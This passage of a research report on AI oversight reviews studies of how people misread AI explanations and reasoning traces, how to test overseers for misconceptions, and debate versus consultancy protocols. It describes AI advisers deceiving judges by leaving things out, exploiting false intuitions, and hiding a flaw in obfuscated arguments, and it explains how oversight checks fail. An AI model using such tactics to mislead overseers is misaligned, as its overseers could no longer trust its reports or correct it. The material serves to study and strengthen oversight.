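Participants then saw all three explanations side by side, which together contained every answer. Many still relied on the explanation they found most intuitive. One had ranked the factors using the what-if curves and, when the contribution chart seemed to agree, took this as proof that ranking was a valid use of the curves. A chatbot that supplied a suitable explanation for each question did not reliably help either. Another participant still wanted to rank the factors from the curves after reading the contribution chart. The interviews covered nine people and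 had no comparison group, so they are good evidence of how these errors arise but not of how common they are.

The researchers then ran an online experiment with 316 people, who saw either a contribution chart or what-if curves. A third of them received only a brief note on what the explanation showed. Another third could also question a chatbot, which told them when a question went beyond the explanation and why. For the rest, the chatbot also gave a second explanation that answered the question. After exploring two examples, everyone worked without the chatbot to answer ten questions about two new applicants. Four could be answered from the explanation, and the right answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

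| Unanswerable questions recognized | Note only | Chatbot states the scope | Chatbot states the scope and supplies the missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| What-if curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Stating the scope improved recognition by 21.0 percentage points for the chart and 17.9 for the curves. Supplying the missing information added another 16.0 and 26.3 points, for total gains of 37.0 and 44.2. All these differences were statistically significant. Accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% to 80.4% for the chart and by 13.4 points for the curves, so people had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. On the answerable questions, the full chatbot was not significantly better than the one that only stated the scope.

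People did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand with the full chatbot than with the note alone. If the researchers had relied on that rating, they would have missed most of the improvement.

The comparison with the note-only group probably makes both chatbots look more effective than they are. People with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the note-only group, and they were told to find out what the explanation could and could not show. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer. No group received extra explanations without a statement of scope, so the claim that extra explanations are not enough still depends on the nine interviews. The test also came straight after the practice, and nobody measured what participants believed beforehand. The results therefore show that people can learn an explanation's limits, but not that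 they gave up a misconception they already held or that the lesson lasted.

### Misreading a reasoning trace

Overseers who can read an AI's full reasoning trace may still misjudge how one step led to another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using traces that the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote while solving easy maths problems. The researchers deleted one sentence of a trace at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions, each asking which of four sentences a later sentence depended on.

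In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the reader has to identify which earlier sentence in the model's reasoning led it to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model began to plan its next step instead. A reader would naturally choose the sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the model could presumably still take the distance from the problem itself if that restatement were missing.

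Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference, and how well people expected to do was unrelated to their scores. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. A panel that discusses a trace and reaches a consensus may therefore still be wrong.

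The average combines two very different results. Participants were right 37.8% of the time about DeepSeek-R1's traces, well above chance, but only 20.9% of the time about Qwen-3's. Levy and colleagues also asked what changes the next sentence, but an overseer usually needs to know what changes the answer. A reader who picks the sentence about 60 metres has understood the argument, even if that sentence did not cause the next one. The experiment is a good reason not to test overseers by asking them to retell how the AI reasoned, since a correct account can look less sensible than a wrong one.

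### How to build a test

A better test asks overseers what the system will do in cases they have not seen, and what the explanation leaves open. An organisation can build one in six steps:

1. Take the written predictions of how the explanation could mislead, such as those based on the eight ways an analogy misleads. For each, write several *conflict cases*, in which the simple picture and the full account give different answers. Note the wrong answer that the simple picture implies, and vary the wording and setting.
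2. Add *ordinary cases*, in which both give the same answer. Mistakes on these suggest carelessness or a more basic confusion.
3. Add claims that sound plausible but that the explanation does not settle.
4. Offer "cannot tell from this explanation" as an answer to every question, and ask how confident the overseer is.
5. Run the system on each case to find the right answers. If the explanation itself predicts the system poorly (low surrogate fidelity), even a careful reader will fail, so check that beforehand.
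6. Give the same test to similar people who have not read the explanation.

For the third step, *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) has a useful table of what ten kinds of explanation leave out. For example, a chart of how much each factor contributed to one decision does not show which factors matter most across all decisions, or how they interact. Xuan and colleagues consider it impractical to warn readers about every omission, but a tester only needs the few that could change an overseer's verdict.

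The test should include cases where the system's output changes and cases where it stays the same. If the output rarely changed, someone who always predicted "the same as before" would do well without understanding anything. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had people predict a model's answers to altered questions, and considered whether their predictions were biased towards its original answer.

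Overseers should be able to look at the explanation during the test, or the test will measure their memory instead of their understanding. They should not see any results until the end, because a single result could correct the misconception that the remaining questions are meant to detect.

### A ten-item test

The clinic manager who approves Python scripts has read this explanation: "A variable is like a labelled box. The script sets `backup` to the appointment list, then deletes the cancelled appointments from `appointments`." The clinic wants to know whether the manager now thinks giving a list a second name creates a separate copy.

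| | Item | Right answer | Answer the box implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `total` is 3. A script sets `old_total` to `total`, then sets `total` to 2. What is `old_total`? | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | A script builds two separate lists, `monday` and `tuesday`, each containing Bea, and deletes Bea from `monday`. Is Bea in `tuesday`? | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | A script deletes Bea from `appointments`, then sets `backup` to `appointments`. Is Bea in `backup`? | No | No |
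| 4 | A script uses the copy command to make `spare` from `appointments`, then deletes Cho from `appointments`. Is Cho in `spare`? | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | A script sets `backup` to `appointments`, then deletes Bea from `appointments`. Is Bea in `backup`? | No | Yes |
| 6 | A script sets `old_prices` to the list `prices`, then changes the first price in `prices` from £20 to £25. What is the first price in `old_prices`? | £25 | £20 |
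| 7 | A script sets `snapshot` to the list `staff`, then adds Dan to `staff`. Is Dan in `snapshot`? | Yes | No |
| 8 | A script sets `archive` to the list `rota`, then deletes every entry in `rota`. Is anything left in `archive`? | No | Yes |
| 9 | The script in the explanation keeps appointments that patients have moved to another day. | Cannot tell | – |
| 10 | The agent tried out the script in the explanation before sending it. | Cannot tell | – |

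Now compare three managers who take the test:

| | Careless | Has the misconception | Knows the explanation's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1–4 (ordinary) | 3 right | 4 right | 4 right |
| Items 5–8 (conflict) | 2 right, 1 box answer, 1 "cannot tell" | 4 box answers | 4 "cannot tell" |
| Items 9–10 (unsettled claims) | 1 right | 2 right | 2 right |
| Total right | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The pattern of answers distinguishes these managers even though the total score does not. The careless manager's mistakes are scattered. The manager with the misconception is wrong only on the conflict cases, always giving the answer that the box analogy implies. The manager who answers "cannot tell" also doesn't know how Python treats lists, but would probably ask before approving the script.

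Carelessness is unlikely to produce the misconception pattern by accident. If four mistakes were equally likely to fall on any of the ten items, the chance that all four would fall on items 5–8 is

1 / (number of ways to choose 4 items from 10) = 1/210 ≈ 0.5%

If three of the four mistakes fall on the conflict cases, the result is harder to interpret, because at least three would fall there by chance about 12% of the time (25/210). The overseer should then answer more conflict cases before anyone decides what went wrong.

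Confidence ratings can help the clinic interpret errors, since people who are guessing often report low confidence. But high confidence should not reassure the clinic. In Xuan and colleagues' study of disease predictions, people who misread two of the four kinds of explanation were significantly more confident than people who recognized their limits.

The conflict cases might also be harder, so the clinic needs a comparison group. If half of the managers who read about boxes give the box answer to items 5–8, but only a tenth of those who never read about them do, the explanation probably caused the mistake. If both groups give that answer equally often, the belief came from somewhere else, and dropping the analogy would not remove it.

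A manager who suspects trick questions may also think harder during a test than on a busy afternoon. The clinic could therefore make sure a few conflict cases can't run on real data, mix them into the scripts the manager reviews in normal work, and see which of the cases the manager approves.

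## Choosing between one adviser and two opposed ones

A test can reveal that an overseer has a misconception, but it won't supply the missing fact when the next proposal arrives. A second AI might supply it if its job is to argue against the first. Using two AIs takes more resources than a single explanation, and experiments have found that it sometimes makes no difference.

### How the two kinds of session work

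Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, give the fullest account of both procedures. Their judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a short story they had not read. A consultancy session went as follows:

1. The judge read the question and both answers, and stated how likely each was to be right.
2. The researchers assigned the consultant one of the answers at random, so the consultant was defending a wrong answer half the time. The judge did not know which it was.
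3. The consultant, who had the story, argued for that answer and could quote short passages. The software highlighted genuine quotes.
4. The judge asked questions and updated the probabilities, and the consultant replied.
5. The judge ended the session at a time of their choosing, and the last probabilities were the verdict.

In a debate, two people had access to the story and each defended a different answer. They wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. In later rounds the judge commented first, then each debater replied and could attack what the other had said. A consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater, so the maximum amount of text a judge received was the same in both kinds of session.

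Judges earned a score that rewarded honest probabilities and short sessions:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who continued three times and finished 90% sure scored −0.30 if that answer was right and −3.47 if it was wrong.

An overseer who reads one AI's explanation is much like the judge in a consultancy. The adviser knows more, answers questions, and decides what to mention. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training from human feedback, in which raters who can't tell true answers from false ones reward whatever sounds true. But most AI systems in use are right more than half the time and haven't been told to defend wrong answers. Consultancy experiments therefore exaggerate how often an overseer will be misled, but they are useful for studying what happens when the AI is wrong.

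### Why an opponent might help

Suppose the hospital's AI proposes a treatment that is unsafe for a patient with stiff arteries, and the panel still thinks of blood vessels as pipes. In a consultancy, a panel member would have to ask whether stiffness matters, but someone who thinks of vessels as pipes has no reason to ask. In a debate, the second AI wins if the panel rejects the proposal, so it has an incentive to bring up the stiff arteries without being asked.

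In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Their proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some support for this. It found that models argued more persuasively for positions they believed, which is reassuring only if those beliefs are true.

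A misleading simplification may contain no lie to refute. To correct it, the opponent has to know what the explanation left out, and the panel has to understand why that matters. Pointing out the omission also has to help the opponent's side. If the proposed treatment is right and the explanation merely gives a false picture of blood vessels, correcting the picture may not help either debater win. If neither corrects it, the panel would approve a good proposal but still have the misconception when it judges the next case.

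### Experiments in which only the advisers had the text

The earliest results were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people familiar with a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. These arguments did not help people who had not read the whole text to choose correctly. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well with the arguments as without them. Later experiments found that extra rounds made little difference, so the shortness of these exchanges may not explain the results.

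Michael and colleagues had more success with skilled debaters. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy several months into the study and the group of participants changed.

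Consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, largely by leaving things out. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning sometimes worked, but the judge had to work out what was missing. Judges scored −1.24 on average in human consultancies and −0.89 in human debates. They would have scored −1 by declaring both answers equally likely at the start and ending the session immediately.

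Debate seems to have helped less with wrong beliefs than with missing evidence. Michael and colleagues also recorded errors in which the dishonest side exploited a judge's false intuition. These made up 29% of the errors in debates and 24% of those in consultancies. Debates produced fewer errors overall, so this kind of error occurred in about 5% of all debates and 6% of all consultancies. That is only six or seven sessions of each kind, but the results provide no evidence that an opponent reliably corrects a judge who already has the wrong idea.

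When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate had no advantage. GPT-4 often repeated quotes it had already used and rarely engaged with its opponent's arguments. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended a wrong answer than when it defended a right one.

A few months later, with better models, debate did help. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo for both roles. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one. The judges were either people or language models, and they could not see the story.

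| Advisers | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the advisers were. Language-model judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Persuasive skill helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer, but helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong one. If this holds for people, an overseer who relies on one AI's explanations will become easier to mislead as the AI gets better at explaining.

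The human judges' confidence was also more useful after a debate. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts from judges who were less than 75% confident, 65% of the verdicts remained and 94% of those were right. A hospital could use the same rule to decide which cases to send to a specialist. Very high confidence still calls for some caution, because in Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

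All this depended on the verified quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that a debater who could invent passages could tell a different story in which the wrong answer was right. For an overseer, the equivalent might be a line from an agent's log or a value from a patient's record, which the software inserts so that neither AI can alter it.

### When the judge can see everything

In these experiments the judges lacked a text, but many overseers have all the documents and still don't understand them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered both situations with nine sets of questions, from reading comprehension to mathematics and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were language models, mostly weaker ones.

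Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. When only the debaters had the text, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than with no adviser, but every judge did better reading the text itself than judging a debate. When there was no hidden text, the two most relevant judges gained little or nothing from debate compared with having no adviser. GPT-3.5 improved slightly (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro's improvement was not significant (p = 0.1). If an overseer can read and use the source, giving them the source is better than having two AIs argue about it.

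Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the AI argues for the answer it prefers, as it would in normal use. Judges usually agreed with a single adviser whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the adviser, judges were much better at rejecting its wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting its right ones.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the costs. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the overseer accepts. Take 100 treatment proposals, of which 84 are right, with invented results for two panels:

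| | One adviser | Adviser and opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted (of 84) | 80 | 72 |
| Wrong proposals accepted (of 16) | 14 | 8 |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate | 88% | 50% |

The opponent prevents six wrong treatments but also eight right ones, which makes the panel slightly less accurate. A hospital might accept that if rejection only sends a proposal to a doctor for a second look, but not if it leaves the patient untreated.

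### What to compare debate with

In the same example, a panel that approved everything would be 84% accurate, more than either of the others. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use a similar case to argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. In the protocol they call OpenTrust, the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Accuracy is excellent if the AI is good, but the judge provides no oversight.

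They also consider consultancy too weak a rival. If the consultant is wrong half the time, showing that debate does better amounts to showing that hearing both sides beats often hearing only the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues had conceded much the same. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

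p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the right answer after hearing an AI argue for it, and p_false is the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer after hearing an AI argue for that. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

They tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a calculator that only some of the advisers could use. Debate favoured the truth most. Consultancy did worse than giving the judge no argument, or a single argument with no chance to reply. They suspect the judge's questions gave the consultant more opportunities to manipulate the judge. This was a small experiment with one weak judge, but Khan and colleagues' human judges also gained nothing from being able to question the debaters. An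 organisation should not assume that letting its overseers ask questions about an explanation in a chat window will protect them.

A more realistic comparison uses an adviser that people know is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions, 75% of which GPT-4 could answer correctly, and told them it was right most of the time. Half of the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before talking to it, and the others only talked to it. Reading both arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but it did improve accuracy when GPT-4 was wrong. This agrees with Kenton and colleagues' finding, but the judges here were people.

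In their second study, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching its claims online, even when the answers were wrong. An overseer with a misconception may likewise search for confirmation and find it.

In double consultancy, one AI writes the best case for each answer. This costs less than a debate, and to a reader the two can look the same. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared double consultancy with one-round debates, in which the debaters never answer each other. The judges saw the same format in both cases, but were more accurate when the models had trained to win debates. So at least part of the advantage came from the training, and an organisation that buys an ordinary model and tells it to "argue both sides" may not get that benefit.

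### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution and defends it, and a second model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. Neither has to defend something it thinks is false. A weaker model, which can see the whole problem and the proposed solution, then judges whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles.

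In three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models tested, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with when the judge heard only the proposer. In the other two, the critic had no effect. The score gave equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, and most of the gain came from rejecting incorrect ones.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better at recognizing correct and incorrect solutions than the judge was on its own, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and its presence led the judge to do less of its own checking. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In the rest, it mostly summarized what the two models had said.

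The experiment had five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it can't show which condition matters more or whether a general difference in ability explains both. The judges were also models, and we don't yet know whether people behave the same way. But a busy overseer might well read two opposing opinions and pick the one that sounded more sensible.

Three further results are useful to anyone who wants to set this up:

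- The critic's first statement produced almost all of the benefit. Later rebuttals neither helped nor hurt, so one critique per proposal is probably enough.
- A second consultant did not close the gap to debate in the programming tests, so the benefit did not come merely from reading more text.
- When critics were wrong, they had mostly endorsed a bad solution. An overseer should therefore give less weight to a critic's approval than to a specific objection.

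Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions before relying on a critic. The clinic from the earlier examples could use 60 old scripts, 30 of which turned out to be faulty. If the manager, who sees only the agent's explanation, catches 12 of the faulty scripts and a critic catches 24, the critic can find faults that the manager misses. The clinic then gives the manager a similar set of scripts with the critiques attached. If the manager still catches only 13, the critic's knowledge isn't helping the manager judge the scripts, and a better critic would not help either.

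The wording of the objection may matter. If the critic says "This script handles the backup unsafely", the manager has to trust one AI over another, but they can test the objection themselves if it says "`backup` and `appointments` are the same list. Delete a name from one and look at the other". The clinic should also include the conflict cases it wrote to test the manager, since a critic built on the same model as the agent may use the same analogy and miss the same fault. Elasky and colleagues found that errors on the visual puzzles mostly came from adopting the proposer's framing of the problem, which is similar to how a misleading simplification affects a reader.

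### Arguments too long to refute

Even an expert critic can fail if the argument is long enough. A dishonest debater can break a claim into many smaller claims, only one of them false, in a way that prevents either side from finding the false one. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates it with prime numbers.

For example, suppose a debater claims that 8,633 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a divisor between 2 and its square root, which is just under 93. So the debater makes five smaller claims: that there is no divisor from 2 to 20, from 21 to 40, from 41 to 60, from 61 to 80, or from 81 to 92. The first four are true, but the last is false because 8,633 is 89 × 97, which an opponent with a calculator can soon find out.

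Now suppose the number has a thousand digits and the argument has a thousand ranges. A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime without finding any divisor, but no publicly known method could find the divisors of a well-chosen one in a reasonable time. The honest debater knows that one of the thousand claims is false but can't tell which. If it has to pick one for the judge to examine, it will pick a true one 999 times out of 1,000 and appear to have lost. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either, so questioning that debater would not help.

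The judge could run the quick test for prime numbers and ignore the debate. Most arguments that overseers face have no such shortcut. If an AI defends a staffing plan with a thousand plausible assumptions, a critic may have good reason to think the total is wrong but be unable to identify the bad assumption.

The prover-estimator protocol changes the honest side's task. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into parts as before. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover may then challenge any probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the example, the estimator could give each of the thousand claims a probability of 99.9%. The prover can't gain by challenging any of these, because it doesn't know which claim is false. Yet if the errors were unrelated, the chance that all thousand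 claims hold would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which is a poor basis for accepting the conclusion.

The protocol comes with a proof that an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent, but the proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly change the conclusion. The thousand-claim argument is not stable. If the estimator had given each claim a probability of 99.99% instead of 99.9%, the chance that every claim holds would have been 90% instead of 37%, and nobody can judge probabilities that finely. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that survives a few small errors, for example one with several independent lines of evidence, and some true claims may have no such argument. The proof also concerns idealized debaters and does not establish that a person could follow the exchange.

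### Accepting a claim only after checks

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, return to a single adviser but do not let its persuasiveness affect the verdict. Their model comes from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier tests a powerful prover by asking it random questions. The verifier is normally a computer that makes no mistakes, but in their model it is a person who may carry out a check incorrectly.

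Their example is an organizer who wants to know whether an AI's conference schedule has any conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. In each round, the organizer picks one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. The organizer rejects the schedule if any check fails, and accepts it only after a preset number of checks have passed. The AI may explain as much as it likes, but its explanations don't affect the decision.

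Three numbers describe each check:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer when the claim is true.

A false claim is certain to fail only if the person carries out the check correctly and the check exposes the error, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). It therefore passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). A true claim passes if the AI answers adequately and the person makes no mistake. When n checks must all be passed, the bounds multiply:

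chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − c₁(1 − q₁)] × … × [1 − cₙ(1 − qₙ)]

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ a₁c₁ × … × aₙcₙ

Each additional check lowers both. A longer review is safer against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail by accident.

Zhang and colleagues work through a case in which an AI has multiplied two large grids of numbers (matrices). The person can test the result with a random list of zeros and ones, and any wrong result escapes this test at most half the time, so q = 0.5. They assume that a = 0.99 and that c is about 0.9915. With five checks:

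false acceptance ≤ (1 − 0.9915 × 0.5)⁵ ≈ 0.033

true acceptance ≥ (0.99 × 0.9915)⁵ ≈ 0.911

Five checks meet a target of at most 5% false acceptance and at least 90% true acceptance. Four would leave false acceptance at 6.5%, and six would lower guaranteed true acceptance to just below 90%.

Random checks work much less well for the schedule. If it has 100 requirements and one conflict, a random check finds the conflict only 1% of the time. With c = 0.9, the organizer would need 332 passed checks to reduce false acceptance to 5%, and a correct schedule would have practically no guaranteed chance of passing them all. Checking every requirement once would be better. The matrix test works because an error anywhere in the grid affects it, whereas each schedule check covers only one requirement. A single flaw in a thousand-step argument is hard to find for the same reason.

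The values of a and c in these examples are assumptions, since no people took part. However, Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another without any prescribed checks. The questioner, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted only 6% to 9% of deliberately wrong answers to graduate-level science questions. On a harder exam, it accepted 32% of the other model's wrong first answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Conversation without prescribed checks may work on questions the overseer partly understands but fail on harder ones.

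### A mistake that every check repeats

The formula doesn't require the rounds to be independent, but it does require c to hold at every point in the review, whatever has happened before. An overseer with a misconception breaks that requirement, so the formula doesn't imply that enough checks will overcome any human weakness.

Suppose the agent claims that the clinic can restore any deleted appointment from `backup`. The manager picks a deleted appointment at random and works out in their head whether `backup` still has it. A manager who believes that `backup` is a separate copy will always conclude that it does. For this manager c is zero, so each factor in the first bound is 1 − 0 × (1 − q) = 1. The bound is 1⁵ = 1 after five checks, and it stays at 1 however many more the manager makes.

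An average success rate can hide a misconception held by only some managers. Suppose one manager in five has the misconception and passes every false claim, while the others carry out 99.15% of checks correctly, again with q = 0.5. On average, managers carry out 79.3% of checks correctly. Putting that average into the formula gives a false acceptance rate of at most 8% after five checks and 0.6% after ten. The real rate can be as high as 22.6% after five checks, and it never falls below 20%, because the managers with the misconception accept every false claim however often they check. Zhang and colleagues warn that a success rate averaged over people or tasks is not evidence for c.

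Using two opposed advisers doesn't remove the problem if the overseer dismisses the opponent's objection for the same wrong reason each time, so five rounds of argument don't necessarily give five separate chances to notice the mistake. An objection can still work, since Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people who had started with a false belief.

Testing the script would help more than adding checks of the same kind. The manager could run it on a practice list, delete Bea, and open `backup` to see whether her name is still there. This only requires reading a list of names, which someone who misunderstands variables can do as reliably as anyone else.

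## Choosing and combining judges who may already be wrong

The clinic manager can get around a misconception by opening a practice list, but the hospital panel cannot test a treatment on a patient. Its members must weigh the advisers' arguments while already believing something false about blood vessels. Many debate experiments reveal little about this situation, because their judges answered questions about a story they had never read and had no reason to hold a view. A few recent experiments have used judges who already held views.

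### People who start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. About half chose the false statement. They then answered a narrower question, such as what American policy on supersonic flight was in the 1970s, and either read a debate about it or questioned one consultant. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the advisers. The project analysed 507 human decisions in total, including those of the panels discussed below.

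| | One consultant (80 people) | Debate (92 people) | Debate, then a related question (89 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, everyone | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% | 50.6% → 58.4% |
| People with the true general belief | 60.4% → 58.3% | 61.7% → 70.2% | 73.2% → 70.7% |
| People with the false general belief | 37.5% → 34.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 31.3% → 47.9% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 57 → 73 | 58 → 68 | 53 → 57 |

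The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it looks larger than it should because the debate group happened to start well below 50%. If everyone in that group had guessed again, its score would probably have risen. The final scores of the debate and consultancy groups differ by only nine points, which could easily happen by chance in samples of this size.

Counting who changed their minds gives better evidence. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right (11%) switched to the wrong one. With a consultant, 16 of 39 people (41%) switched from wrong to right and 18 of 41 (44%) from right to wrong. So debate was no better than consultancy at correcting people who were wrong, but it rarely misled people who were right.

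People with the false general belief gained the most from debate, but their accuracy stayed below 50% in every version of the experiment. Before the debate they were wrong 80% of the time, as expected of people applying a misconception. Afterwards they did about as well as if they had guessed, which is still not good enough for approving treatments. None of the changes within these subgroups was significant after correction for multiple tests.

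The beliefs in this experiment were also fairly weak. Only 67% of people's first answers to the narrower question agreed with their general belief, and the researchers had deliberately picked unfamiliar topics. A panel member who has used the pipe analogy for months may be harder to persuade.

### Whether the belief changed or only the answer

After a debate or any other correction, an overseer may reject one bad proposal and still approve another a week later that has different details but depends on the same fact.

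The 89 people in the last column of the table were tested on exactly this. They read a debate on one question, then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, after the debate about American policy, they might be asked whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone the debate had convinced that supersonic airliners existed could work out the answer without having read about the crash.

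These people were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as those who answered the question under debate, and Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit seems to carry over. The evidence for this is weak. A test of whether 58.4% differs from guessing gave p = 1.0 after correction for the large number of tests in the study. Without the correction, p would be about 0.14, which is less discouraging, but 52 right answers out of 89 are still compatible with guessing. The similarity between the two debate groups is also weak evidence, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The starting figure of 50.6% comes from different questions, which may have been harder.

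The experiment also gave the belief a better chance to change than an ordinary debate would. The debaters had to argue from the general statements, so one of them pointed out that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976. A debate about a single treatment might never mention that arteries stretch. Everyone also answered soon afterwards, so we don't know whether the correction would outlast the continued influence effect.

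An organisation can still copy the idea by giving overseers new conflict cases after a debate.

### Strong opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied COVID-19, a subject on which people had firmer views. They recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical. The participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o played the advisers and cited scientific sources.

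Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Surprisingly, people who accepted the consensus did worst with a consultant, and their accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. When they were right and a consultant argued against them, they kept their answer only 40% of the time, compared with 61% for sceptics. A sound general view of a subject therefore did little to protect people against a fluent argument about a particular claim. Sceptics improved with both protocols, and debate did not help them significantly more than consultancy.

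Consultancy also raised some mistaken people's confidence more than debate did. Among those who accepted the consensus and were wrong both before and after a session, confidence rose by 20 points with a consultant and by 10 with a debate. Sceptics showed no such difference.

As in Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate mainly helped people who were already right keep their answers. Among people who began at least 70% confident in the right answer, 13% switched to the wrong one after a debate, compared with 27% after a consultancy. Among those who began at least 70% confident in the wrong answer, 33% switched to the right one after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, but this difference was not significant.

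A single adviser can correct a misconception very well if the adviser is right. When the consultant defended the true answer against someone who was wrong, that person switched 75% of the time. Overall, people ended up right in 84% of the sessions with a truthful consultant and 37% of those with an untruthful one. If *a* is the share of sessions in which the consultant is right, consultancy matches debate's 70.1% when

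84a + 37(1 − a) = 70.1

which gives a ≈ 0.70. If people responded in the same way to an ordinary AI adviser, any adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would produce higher average accuracy than a debate. The reason to pay for an opponent is to protect people in the remaining cases, where a single adviser leaves most of them wrong.

### Judges who already know the AI's answer

Overseers usually know what the AI has proposed and that it is often right, and this biases them before any argument begins. Recchia and colleagues call this "implicit consultancy" and warn that it could weaken even a well-designed debate.

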